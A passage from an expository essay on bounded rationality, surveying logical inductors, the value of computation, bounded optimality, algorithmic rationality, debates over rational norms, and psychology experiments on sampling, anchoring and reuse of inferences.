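Another objection to the definition of a logical inductor is that it allows any prices over any finite number of days. A reasoner could read its beliefs from a lookup table for the first million years, switch to the real algorithm afterwards, and count as a logical inductor throughout, even if the table were full of errors. Ngo's imaginary table, by contrast, had to contain the best action for every input. The theory shows that sensible beliefs about unfinished calculations are possible in principle, but we can't use it to determine whether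 a reasoner with a finite life has them.

### Learning which advice to follow

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach from beliefs to decisions. In one example, an agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. The only course Bayesian decision theory supports is to compute the digit. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance with the computing power available, taking the 0.6 seems clearly right.

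Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then sees the reward of that option only. It also has a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
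- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test that hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a new remote digit of π and a sure reward x, which varies. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises x. That promise is always correct, so the agent can't keep estimating its reward at less than x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. A hundred tests of it yield about 50 in total, more than the promised 49, so the agent can't keep estimating less than 0.49 either. The same reasoning applies to 0.499. If a hypothesis promises 0.8 for the digit, a hundred tests yield about 30 less than promised, and the agent may ignore it.

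The agent's estimates therefore rise to at least 1/2 or x, whichever is larger. Since these estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, the agent must earn that much. If it can't predict the digits, it can earn that much only by almost always choosing the digit when x is below 1/2 and the sure reward when x is above 1/2.

The theory also covers decisions in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1/2, and option B gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses A and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance. If it knew it would choose A, then B would be worth 1 and it would choose B instead. If it knew it would choose B, then B would be worth 0 and it would choose A instead. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose A and expect 1/2, because it receives 0 whenever it tests a hypothesis that recommends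 B.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that agents with limited computing power can meet these conditions. They also prove that if every decision includes an option that guarantees at least some fixed reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average, so it avoids Dutch books in the long run. The agent also learns to value a lottery at its average payoff, whether the lottery is truly random or only looks random to every program the agent considers.

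But the agent learns by acting on advice that may be bad. It can recover from mistakes when the stakes are small and it has many more decisions to make, but if it has to test a hypothesis many times, one test may go badly enough to destroy it. The theory also covers only the immediate reward from each decision, not the effects on later ones.

Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on an unproved conjecture, or how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem. Their agent must eventually treat remote binary digits of π as even bets, but it needn't do so at first. Its first bets depend on which hypotheses it tries first and how far it trusts them before it has any results. These starting assumptions work much like a prior.

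## Choosing which computations to carry out

A logical inductor works through sentences whether or not any decision depends on them. An agent with ten minutes to decide has to choose what to work out and when to stop. Icard suggests treating inference as an action, which is worth taking if it helps the agent reach its goal. For example, a waiter who brings three dishes to a table of three and learns who ordered two of them concludes that the third person ordered the remaining dish. Countless other conclusions follow from the same facts, but the waiter needs only this one to serve it.

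### Satisficing

From the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people usually satisfice, which means they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it instead of looking for the best one.

Suppose you are selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be anything from £200,000 to £300,000, and waiting for each one costs you £2,000. The best rule is to accept the first offer of at least £280,000. If you have an offer of exactly £280,000, the next one has a one in five chance of being better, by £10,000 on average, so the expected gain from waiting is £2,000, the same as the cost. If waiting cost £8,000, the lowest offer worth accepting would be £260,000.

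In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian accept that one can calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems. They object that only the level can vary, while the rest of the agent's design stays fixed.

Simon also distinguished substantive rationality, which concerns what someone chooses or believes, from procedural rationality, which concerns how they got there. *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes his definition that behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". An experienced chess player with three minutes left may use them well and still choose a move that a week's analysis would refute, while a beginner may find the best move by accident. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI are standards for the outcome alone, so by those standards the beginner's move is better.

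### The value of one more calculation

To say which deliberation is appropriate, we need a way to compare its benefits with the time and computation it takes. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how much someone should pay for a piece of information, and James Matheson applied the same idea to computations. In *Selecting Computations*, Tolpin and Shimony (2014) distinguish the object-level problem of which action to take in the world from the linked metalevel problem of which computations to do first.

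Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. B's expected value is 9, so an agent that decides at once takes A and gets 10. If the agent first calculates B's true value, it switches to B when B is worth 14 and otherwise stays with A. It then gets 12 on average, so the calculation is worth doing only if the resources it uses are worth less than 2. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the value of the resources used, so it would be 0.5 if those resources were worth 1.5.

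A calculation that can't change the choice has no benefit. If B were worth either 4 or 9.5, finding out which would be pointless.

A rough calculation may be better than an exact one. Suppose a quick method gives the right value for B 80 per cent of the time. If it gives 14, B's expected value is 12 and the agent takes B. If it gives 4, the agent stays with A. The average payoff is 11, so the quick method adds only half as much as the exact one. But if running it reduces the payoff by 0.2, its net value is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the exact method. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (2013, first presented in 1987), Horvitz recommends comparing approximate methods in this way. He was especially interested in methods whose answers improve steadily, because the agent can repeatedly decide whether to compute further or act on the partial result.

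Looking only one step ahead can mislead an agent. Suppose the exact calculation has two stages, each giving an even or odd number with equal probability, and B is worth 14 only if both numbers are even or both are odd. The first number alone leaves the chance that B is worth 14 at 50 per cent, so an agent that judged each stage separately would never start. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives a definition from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that avoids this mistake. They take the improvement from doing a computation and then continuing in the best possible way, and subtract a penalty for every computation involved. If the penalty is 0.5 per stage, the first stage has a value of 2 − 1 = 1. The agent stops and acts when no computation has a positive value.

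This definition makes thinking a planning problem of its own, in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are its computations. In a simple version, a program chooses a move in a board game by playing out random games from each candidate move and counting the wins. This resembles gambling on several slot machines with unknown odds, except that the gambler loses money on every bad pull, while a simulated defeat only uses up the program's time. Tolpin and Shimony therefore class such simulations as a selection problem, a type of problem from statistics in which only the final choice matters. The theory of selection problems is less developed than that of the slot-machine problem, which mathematicians understand well.

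### The cost of deciding whether to compute

Working out that the calculation was worth 2 took some arithmetic, and working out whether that arithmetic was worth doing would take more. *Some issues with Bayesian epistemology* argues that an agent can't account for the resources that computation uses just by adding them to the decision problem, because finding out how much it uses and reasoning about that also takes computation, and so on forever.

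This regress would matter little if each level of deliberation took much less computation than the one below. But according to Russell and Subramanian, the metalevel problem is often harder than the original one.

Economists have models of "rational inattention", in which taking in information carries a penalty and a person chooses how much to take in. A shopper might glance at a price instead of studying it, for example. The essay argues that these models don't avoid the regress, because the penalty applies to getting information from the world to the person, who then applies Bayes' rule to it perfectly. The models therefore cover what information a person has, but not how the person reasons with it. In such a model, anyone who read the number 8,051 clearly would know its factors at once.

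According to the essay, a fixed-point argument might stop the regress, but the result would probably no longer look like Bayesian reasoning. Lipman (1991) had already given such an argument in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. Lipman imagines someone choosing between $100 and f(1) dollars, where f(1) might be 0 if a particular 500-digit number is prime and 200 otherwise. The person can read the definition of f but is logically uncertain about f(1), so they treat both values as possible.

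The person's options then multiply:

1. They can take the $100 or take f(1).
2. Because they are unsure about f(1), they can also try to calculate or approximate it.
3. Because they are unsure how hard the calculation is, or whether their calculator can do it, they can also buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language.
4. Because they are unsure whether the book would help, they have further options, and so on.

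Lipman asks whether this list can ever include every way of reducing the person's uncertainty about anything on it. Such a list is a fixed point, because repeating the process adds nothing. Going through all the finite levels isn't generally enough, because a procedure might use a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end. That procedure belongs to no finite level, so the combined list leaves it out. The construction therefore continues beyond the finite levels, using ordinal numbers, which extend counting past any endless sequence. Lipman proves that the list eventually stops growing if there is a limit, even an extremely high one, on how much a single computation can reveal.

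Lipman says that once the list is complete, we have to assume the person takes whichever option looks best to them, because every way of thinking further is already among the options. Only the economist describing the person goes through the infinite sequence, to show that a suitable description exists.

So it isn't contradictory to say that a limited agent chooses the procedure it considers best. But the proof doesn't show how to find the complete list, and it doesn't help someone decide whether to start a calculation. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve uncertainty about itself. As for the essay's doubt about Bayesian reasoning, the proof assumes almost nothing about the agent's first impressions, which needn't follow logic.

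In Lipman's account, those first impressions largely determine which computations an agent carries out, and they can depend on how someone presents the problem. Suppose a player has a table of 45,000 strategies, and the second is always better than the first. The player will probably notice this and avoid the first. If the better strategy is in row 20,000 instead, the player may well miss it. The order of the rows wouldn't matter to an ideal Bayesian. Lipman leaves open where the impressions come from, and calls the formation of priors "an important and difficult problem".

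### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian approach the problem from the designer's side. They ask which program a given machine should run. An agent is bounded optimal if it runs the best one:

```
Among all programs l that machine M can run, choose the one that maximises

sum over environments E of p(E) × V(l, M, E)
```

Here p(E) is the probability that the agent will find itself in environment E, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in E. The definition needs no separate penalty for thinking time, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that searched every line to the end might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of them has the highest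 expected score under tournament rules, so the machine can always meet the standard the definition sets.

Choosing a program also avoids a problem with choosing the best deliberation separately for each decision. If the question is how to factor 8,051, the successful deliberation that takes the least computation is to print "83 and 97" immediately. But the designer has to choose a program before knowing which questions will come up, so one that always printed those two numbers would be a poor choice, even though no program could do better on this question.

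The probabilities p(E) are the designer's prior. The agent needn't contain a prior or a utility function, and Russell and Subramanian deliberately leave open whether it thinks at all. A lookup table could be bounded optimal in a world with few possible inputs, although Block's table of conversations would not fit in any machine. On this account, neither a prior nor inference is essential to a well-designed agent, and each is worth including only if its benefits justify the memory and time it uses.

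### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian illustrate bounded optimality with a machine that reads postcodes and sends letters to bins. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and the machine jams if it hasn't dispatched one letter before the next arrives. It can use various neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. It can also put a letter in the reject bin, which takes no time.

In a simplified case, a fast network needs 1 second and is right 60 per cent of the time, and a slow one needs 4 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. The next letter is equally likely to come after 2 seconds or after 8. Always using the fast network sorts 60 per cent of letters correctly. Always using the slow one sorts only 45 per cent correctly, because half the time it doesn't finish. Running the fast network first and then the slow one, and using the best answer available when the next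 letter comes, sorts 75 per cent correctly.

The simulation used 40 networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. When six letters arrived per minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence also handled more variable arrival times better. If each letter's arrival time were known exactly, the most accurate single network that could finish in time would be enough.

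The finished machine runs its networks in a fixed order and stops when a letter arrives, so it spends no time calculating the value of each computation. The designer has already compared the possible orders, using the accuracy and speed of the networks and the probabilities of different arrival times. This stops the regress for the machine, but the designer still has to decide how carefully to make the comparison.

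### Is the best program harder to find than the answer?

For the mail sorter, there are about 10¹² ways to choose from 40 networks and run them from least to most accurate, but Russell and Subramanian's method can find the best one in roughly a million steps. The networks' accuracies needn't be known exactly. If training produces networks within one percentage point of the best for each running time, and the estimates of their accuracy are also within one point, the resulting sequence falls at most three points short of the optimum.

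In other, less encouraging cases, the number of steps grows with the networks' total running time. Russell and Subramanian report a proof by John Binder that if a designer has to look up the probabilities of different deadlines one at a time, any method may need exponentially many look-ups. This difficulty arises even for agents that only run a list of procedures in order. Searching all the programs that fit in 8 megabytes is infeasible. Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably a difficult goal for richer classes of program.

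To make the goal easier to reach, they define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if there is some constant k such that, in every sufficiently complex environment, the program running on a machine k times faster does at least as well as any other program on the original machine. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms by how their running time grows.

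One benefit is that a designer no longer needs to know the deadline. Suppose the designer has a good program for each of the deadlines 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. The agent runs them in turn and uses the best answer it has when the deadline comes. If the deadline is 5 seconds, the program designed for 8 seconds is good enough. Running the first four programs takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times faster, which is within the deadline. The same calculation works for any deadline, so a fourfold increase in speed makes up for not knowing it. In the mail-sorting simulation, a program of this type on a machine four times faster beat the best specialised program at every arrival rate tested.

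If there is no deadline but delay makes an answer less valuable, the agent also needs to know when to stop. In Russell and Subramanian's nearly optimal design, the designer sets an aspiration level and the agent stops once an answer reaches it, as in Simon's satisficing.

Asymptotic bounded optimality is useful only if the constant is small, because a program that needs a machine a billion times faster could meet the definition and still be worthless today.

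Finding the best program is hard, but the designer has to do it only once, and the agent benefits every time it runs. A sorter running non-stop at six letters a minute handles about 3.2 million letters a year, so a 7 per cent improvement is worth as much as sorting another 220,000. The designer can also use a larger computer and take months over a choice that the agent would have to make in seconds. These advantages disappear for a problem that comes up only once.

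The better argument for bounded optimality is that a bounded-optimal program would work on the machine in question, so every improvement a designer finds is an improvement in what the agent does. A defender could also argue that a standard may be correct even if nobody can find the program that meets it, but defenders of the ideal Bayesian say the same about their standard, so this reply can't show that bounded optimality is better.

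### Agents that pay to run algorithms

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* gives the machine a fixed speed and memory. Another approach lets agents use as much computation as they like but reduces their utility for using it. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) traces the two approaches in game theory to Abraham Neyman, who limited the players' computation, and Ariel Rubinstein, who counted it against their utility.

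Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass developed the second approach. In their 2014 paper *Algorithmic Rationality*, each player chooses an algorithm, and the player's utility depends on both the algorithm's output and its complexity. Complexity might mean running time, memory, program length or some combination of these.

Their opening example is a game about prime numbers. You see a large random odd number and must decide whether it is prime. A right answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer wins $1. Guessing is worthwhile only if you are more than 99.9 per cent sure. About 97 per cent of odd numbers around 2¹⁰⁰ are not prime, so someone who always said "not prime" would usually be right but would lose about $27 a game on average. Traditional game theory recommends testing the number and giving the right answer, however long the number is. Once testing costs more than the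 extra dollar it can win, declining is the better choice. (A modern computer can test a number of this size almost instantly, so the example best suits someone working by hand.)

In the model, advice can also be valuable even if it would be worthless to an ideal agent. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) describes a safe that contains a secret number worth $1 million and has a combination 40 binary digits long. You can buy a hint, the first 20 digits of the combination. The hint reveals nothing about the secret number, and an agent with unlimited computation wouldn't need it because it could try every combination. But if you have time for only 2²⁰ attempts, about a million, your chance of opening the safe without the hint is about one in a million, so your expected winnings are around 95 cents. With the hint, only 2²⁰ combinations remain, so you are certain to open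 the safe. The hint is therefore worth nearly the whole $1 million.

Counting computation against an agent's payoff can also make it reasonable to ignore evidence. Suppose you win $1 for correctly guessing a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and you can read independent reports, one at a time, that are each right 80 per cent of the time. If reading a report costs more than about 7 cents but less than 30, you should read one and stop, even though the later reports might all contradict it. Halpern and Pass use this sort of calculation to explain why first impressions influence people so much. It also helps explain how two people who start with slightly different beliefs can end up further apart after being offered the same evidence.

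In games with several players, charging for computation can change which strategies are stable. An example is a prisoner's dilemma repeated for a known number of rounds, in which a player gets 3 when both cooperate and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. In the standard theory both players defect throughout, because defecting is better in the last round, therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the start. If one player uses tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move, the other can gain only by defecting in the last round. This gains 2 but requires keeping count of the rounds. If payoffs lose 1 per cent of their value each round, that gain is worth only 0.013 at the start of a 500-round game. If the charge for the memory needed to count is larger than that, both players do best to stay with tit for tat.

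When two players each choose an algorithm, sometimes there is no pair of algorithms that both would want to keep. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that computation lowers a player's payoff, and that choosing at random takes more computation than always playing the same move. If your opponent randomises, you do better by playing rock every time, because you compute less and your average result is no worse. The same goes for your opponent. But if neither of you randomises, at least one can gain by switching to the move that beats the other's.

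Halpern and Pass acknowledge two weaknesses in the model. It leaves out the computation players would need to find the best algorithm. They avoid the regress by assuming that players have enough experience to know how each algorithm performs. In their decision-theory paper, they also acknowledge that the model omits the computation needed to estimate how likely an algorithm is to finish in time or give the right answer. They suggest extending the model so that algorithms compute probabilities and utilities as well as actions.

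Second, a suitable choice of costs can make almost any behaviour optimal. Halpern and Pass reply that people do keep strategies they know to be imperfect because switching is a nuisance. That is true, but an explanation based on costs is convincing only if there is some evidence of what the costs are besides the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

### Do limits change what is rational?

By the standard of the ideal agent, someone halfway through factoring 8,051 is making a mistake if they give a probability of 2/3 to the factors being 83 and 97. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood pictures ideal rationality as "an angel perched inside the thinker's head", who knows everything about the thinker's mental states and does any calculation required. If rationality means this, a person's limits may excuse them for falling short of the standard but don't lower it.

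Thorstad leans towards the opposite view. Nobody thinks that rationality could require you to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, and it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when you could take the train. Thorstad sees no reason to treat the mind differently. Rationality can't require you to do a calculation that is beyond you, and it may be irrational to do one that would take time from something more important. On this view, the person with a probability of 2/3 may need no excuse.

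Thorstad also describes a compromise on which both sides are right because they are assessing different things. On this view, the belief is defective, but the person reasoned as well as they could, and avoiding the belief would have taken more effort than it was worth. Simon went further and counted a belief as rational if the process that produced it was rational. Abelard Podgorski's question of how quickly someone should respond to new evidence gives a reason to at least start with the process. We can't say how much delay is reasonable until we know how the person should think about the evidence and how long that takes, though many theories require the belief to change at once.

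The ideal standard is useful even if it isn't a guide to action. The calculation about option B was worth 2 because it would have led the agent to the better option, and we couldn't measure that improvement without some idea of the right answer. So bounded norms rely on correct answers to measure the benefit of thinking, and they also count the resources thinking uses, which ideal norms leave out. This doesn't settle which norms should be called "rational", but it makes the compromise more attractive than a view that discards either kind.

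Jennifer Carr objects that bounded standards may be merely conventional. Many sets of rules for forming beliefs are equally reliable, a limited mind can use only a few rules, and a society's choice among these sets may be as arbitrary as which side of the road to drive on. Thorstad replies that this is a problem only for theories that base rationality on social agreement. One can judge a way of thinking by how accurate the resulting beliefs are, or by how much good it does, without appealing to convention.

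Carr also objects that bounded standards depend too much on context. The difficulty is deciding which limits to hold fixed. If we hold none fixed, the standard is the angel's again. If we hold all of them fixed, including a person's present habits of thought, then nobody could have reasoned otherwise and every mistake counts as rational. Russell and Subramanian can hold the hardware fixed and let the program vary, but that line is much harder to draw for a person, whose memory and speed at arithmetic improve with practice.

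## Evidence on whether people infer, sample or remember

Researchers who want to know how well people use their limited minds also have to decide which limits to hold fixed. Many psychologists hold fixed the basic operations a brain can perform and the time each one takes, and ask how best to combine them. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best procedure for making a judgement as follows:

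```
Among all procedures h that a given brain can run, choose the one that maximises

expected utility of the result of h − expected cost of the time and resources h uses
```

The definition includes the second term because time and attention used on one judgement are not available for the next. It applies bounded optimality, the standard of running the best program for the hardware, to one judgement at a time. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that counting and recalling a memory are among the brain's basic operations but that applying Bayes' theorem is not. In their view, evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the work of finding the maximum, so people usually have a simple rule ready when they need one and don't work out the maximum themselves.

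To use the definition, a researcher describes the problem a person faces and assumes a set of operations and the resources each one uses. The researcher then derives the best procedure and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions are wrong, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

People with the same prior and the same evidence could reach their answers in different ways. One might work out the posterior, another might draw a few samples from it, and a third might recall the answer to a similar question. Researchers can sometimes distinguish these methods experimentally by measuring how answers vary and what changes them.

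### Deciding from one or two samples

When people are told that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked to predict its total baking time, their median answer is close to the ideal Bayesian's, but individual answers vary a lot. If everyone computed the best answer from the same prior, they would all give the same answer. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out in *One and Done?* that the spread of the answers roughly matches the spread of the posterior, so a range of baking times with a posterior probability of 10 per cent gets about 10 per cent of the answers. The same pattern appears, with some exceptions, when people predict the lengths of poems and films or the reigns of pharaohs. It looks as if each person draws one or a few possibilities from the posterior and bases their answer on those.

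A second experiment they discuss supports the same conclusion. More than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven test items. Their average classifications fitted a Bayesian model that weights every possible sorting rule by its posterior probability, but each person's seven answers looked as if they came from only one or two rules.

Statisticians often use hundreds or thousands of samples, but Vul and colleagues show that whether one or two are too few depends on what the samples are for. Suppose one of two options is right, and the posterior gives the first a probability of 0.7. An ideal agent always picks the first and is right 70 per cent of the time. An agent that draws one sample and follows it picks the first option 70 per cent of the time, so it is right 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). If every value of the posterior probability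 is equally likely, the ideal agent is right 75 per cent of the time on average, the one-sample agent 67 per cent and a guesser 50 per cent.

Further samples add little accuracy and take time. If acting takes two seconds and drawing a sample takes a quarter of a second, an hour of decisions turns out like this in their model:

| Samples per decision | Chance of being right | Decisions in an hour | Right answers | Right minus wrong |
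|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1,800 | 900 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 1,600 | 1,067 | 533 |
| 3 | 70% | 1,309 | 916 | 524 |
| 11 | 73% | 758 | 554 | 350 |

One sample is best here whether or not wrong answers carry a penalty. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best as long as an action takes less than about ten times as long as taking a sample. They speculate that ratios near ten are realistic for most laboratory tasks.

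The model predicts that people will draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this on 25 published studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would occur. In such studies people often choose each outcome about as often as it happens, as they would if each guess followed a single sample. The more often they choose the more likely outcome, the more samples they seem to be using. Across the studies, the estimated number of samples rose with the money at stake (correlation 0.61, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). This is only supporting evidence, because the studies differed in many other ways and the estimates assume that people sample.

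A larger gap in the theory is that it assumes every sample is an exact draw from the posterior, and getting one can be as hard as the whole problem. For example, after someone sees the product 8,051, all the posterior probability is on 83 and 97, so one sample is enough, but drawing it means factoring the number. Vul and colleagues accept that producing a single sample may take complicated calculations. Their result is therefore about how many samples to draw, though most of the work of inference may be in drawing the first one.

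Small samples are also dangerous when a rare outcome is disastrous. In Russian roulette, a player who imagines one spin of the revolver has a five in six chance of imagining an empty chamber. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might deliberately oversample high-stakes outcomes, which could also explain why extreme events come to mind so easily.

### Few samples or few memories?

Someone who remembers only two cakes will also give an answer that looks as if it came from a small sample. Critics of the Bayesian reading have proposed that each person knows a few cases and that the full distribution exists only across the group.

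Vul and colleagues asked people to guess the price of a product, such as a diamond ring, several times. Each person's guesses varied much less than real prices do, but people's average guesses differed from one another about as much as real prices do. Either each person had a narrow and mistaken idea of the prices, or they knew the range but kept reusing the same few samples.

Other experiments suggest that people reuse their earlier answers. When people answer the same question twice, their answers differ more if more time passes between them. The answers also differ more in people with poor working memory, even without a delay. If both answers came from a fixed and mistaken belief, forgetting the first shouldn't make the second so different. These findings suggest that people can draw on more knowledge than a single answer reveals, but they don't show that anyone has a complete prior.

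### Adjustments that stop early

When a computer can't sample from a posterior directly, it can often start from some value and repeatedly propose changes, accepting or rejecting each one by a rule that makes the values follow the posterior in the long run. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) found that an agent with limited time may do best to stop long before the values follow the posterior, even though stopping early biases its estimate towards the starting value.

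People's estimates have a similar bias, called anchoring. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether African countries made up a higher or lower percentage of United Nations members than the number it showed. People then estimated the percentage, and their estimates were biased towards that number.

Stopping early might be sensible. Suppose your first guess is 16 minutes out, each adjustment halves the remaining error, and you lose 10 points for each minute of error. The first adjustment saves 80 points, the second 40, the third 20 and the fourth 10. If the time for an adjustment is worth 15 points, it is best to make three, which leaves an error of 2 minutes. If it is worth 30 points, it is best to make two, which leaves an error of 4 minutes. The bias should therefore increase with the value of time and decrease as the penalty for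 errors rises.

Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this prediction online. Participants learned a bus's timetable and saw ten past departures, then predicted when a passenger who reached the stop at a given time would leave. Each person made 20 predictions under each of four schemes, which combined a penalty of 0 or 30 points per second taken to answer with a penalty of 0 or 10 points per unit of error. In the first experiment, participants started from their own guesses. In the second, they first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a suggested time, which served as the anchor.

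The researchers estimated how far people moved from their anchor towards the actual departure time:

| Penalty | Own anchor (24 people) | Suggested anchor (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| For errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| For neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| For both | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| For time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |

As the theory predicts, people adjusted most when they were penalized only for errors and least when they were penalized only for time. They also predicted longer delays after a late suggestion (12.06 minutes on average) than after an early one (10.03 minutes).

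These percentages exaggerate the bias. The experimenters drew each departure time at random from the times still possible after the passenger arrived, so nobody could have predicted it exactly. Even an ideal forecaster's predictions would have varied less than the actual times and would have looked like incomplete adjustments. The differences between the schemes are better evidence, because the experimenters randomised their order and chose the pattern of delays independently of the penalties. Lieder and colleagues point out that with only two levels of each penalty, they can't tell whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

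### Reusing earlier inferences

In the bus experiments, people may have worked out each answer from scratch and stopped early. Other experiments test whether people reuse conclusions from one question to answer the next. In 2014, Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman reported that when people answered a simple question before a more complex one that included it, their first answer helped predict their second, and they answered the complex question faster.

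In *Remembrance of Inferences Past*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments in which people answered two questions in a row about natural scenes. The second answer depended systematically on how the first question was worded, but only when the two questions were related.

For example, suppose someone is told that a photograph contains a table and asked how likely it is also to contain "a chair, a cup or anything else beginning with C". Chairs and cups bring other household objects to mind, so they give a high estimate. If the question mentions "a canoe, a cow or anything else beginning with C", the same person may think of fewer plausible objects and give a lower estimate, although both questions cover the same set. If they are then asked about objects beginning with C or D and reuse their estimate for C, they will carry its error into the new answer.

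An agent that only looked up answers in a table of prior probabilities would give the same second answer whatever the first question had been. An agent that inferred each answer afresh might get both wrong, but its errors would be independent. Suppose the right answer to the second question is 0.6. With fresh inference, one person might answer 0.5 and another 0.7, but people who had read about chairs would give the same average as people who had read about canoes. If people reuse their work on the first question, the two groups' averages will differ, perhaps 0.65 against 0.55. No single prior can then account for both groups' answers, even though the groups have the same knowledge and see the same photographs.

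The first question could be evidence, because people may assume that nobody would mention a canoe without a reason. It would then have some influence even on an ideal Bayesian. The influence disappeared when the questions were unrelated, which fits both reuse and this explanation, since a sensible listener would ignore an irrelevant hint. The effect of memory load is harder to explain by treating the first question as a hint.

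According to *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, a 2017 paper by the same researchers, people might store either the possibilities they thought of or only a summary, such as an overall probability. A summary takes less memory but is less flexible. Someone who remembers only "about 60 per cent" can use that number to answer a broader question, but can't say how many of the objects they thought of were wooden. In both papers, the researchers gave participants an extra mental task and found evidence that people store summaries.

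### Learning which questions to expect

Reuse can also happen over a much longer period. Someone who has met thousands of questions of a certain kind may learn a quick way of getting from question to answer, much as a neural network does in training. Dasgupta (2019) argues in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* that such shortcuts save computation by relying on patterns in past questions, and so lead to mistakes on questions that break those patterns.

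This could explain the old puzzle of why people give too little weight to the prior in some experiments and too little to the evidence in others. Suppose an urn is type A with probability 0.9 and type B otherwise, and someone draws a ball of a colour that is twice as common in type B. The correct odds in favour of A are 9 × 1/2 = 4.5, a probability of about 82 per cent. Ignoring the prior gives 33 per cent, and ignoring the ball gives 90 per cent.

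Tempered updating describes both mistakes, and milder versions of them, with two exponents:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

Bayes' rule sets a and b to 1. With a = 1/2, the odds in the example fall to 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, a probability of 60 per cent. With b = 1/2, they rise to about 6.4, or 86 per cent. The formula measures how strongly someone responds to each source of information, but it doesn't explain why a is low for one person and b is low for another.

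*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the weights people give to priors and evidence depend on practice. On this account, a mind with limited capacity learns a mapping from questions to answers that is most accurate for the questions it meets most often. If the evidence was usually decisive in those questions, the mapping will respond mainly to evidence and underreact to a strong prior. If the prior was usually decisive, it will respond mainly to the prior and underreact to strong evidence. In the paper's experiment, changing the mix of questions changed which of these two mistakes people made. Two people can therefore accept the same prior, see the same evidence and still disagree because they have practised different inferences.

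### Levy's objection

Some researchers take results like these to show that people are rational. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, replies that Bayesian epistemology requires beliefs to obey Bayes' rule, and a mind that only approximates the rule can violate it badly.

Levy's main example is how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. In a well-known model, people simulate the tower with roughly Newtonian physics and a few random variations. The model's designers estimate that people run three to seven simulations. But other researchers found that people sometimes judge a tower more likely to fall with its red bricks landing in front of the blue ones than to fall at all. This is a mistake, because the first can't happen without the second. Supporters of the model explain it by supposing that people simulate only part of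 the scene. Levy accepts that this may explain the fallacy, but says it doesn't make the fallacy rational.

Levy thinks people don't meet either of the usual conditions for being approximately rational. A procedure normally counts as an approximation because someone chose it as a substitute that takes less computation than the exact method, or because its answer is very close to the exact one. People don't usually choose how their minds work, and a handful of simulations doesn't give an answer that close. The first condition seems too strict, because evolution or learning could favour a procedure that saves computation without anyone choosing it. The objection based on the second is harder to answer. An agent that draws one sample and fully believes it assigns a probability of 0 or 1 where the ideal agent assigns 0.7. Its choices suffer less than its beliefs, since it is right 58 per cent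 of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the ideal agent. Vul and colleagues have a good defence of people's choices, but it doesn't extend to their beliefs.

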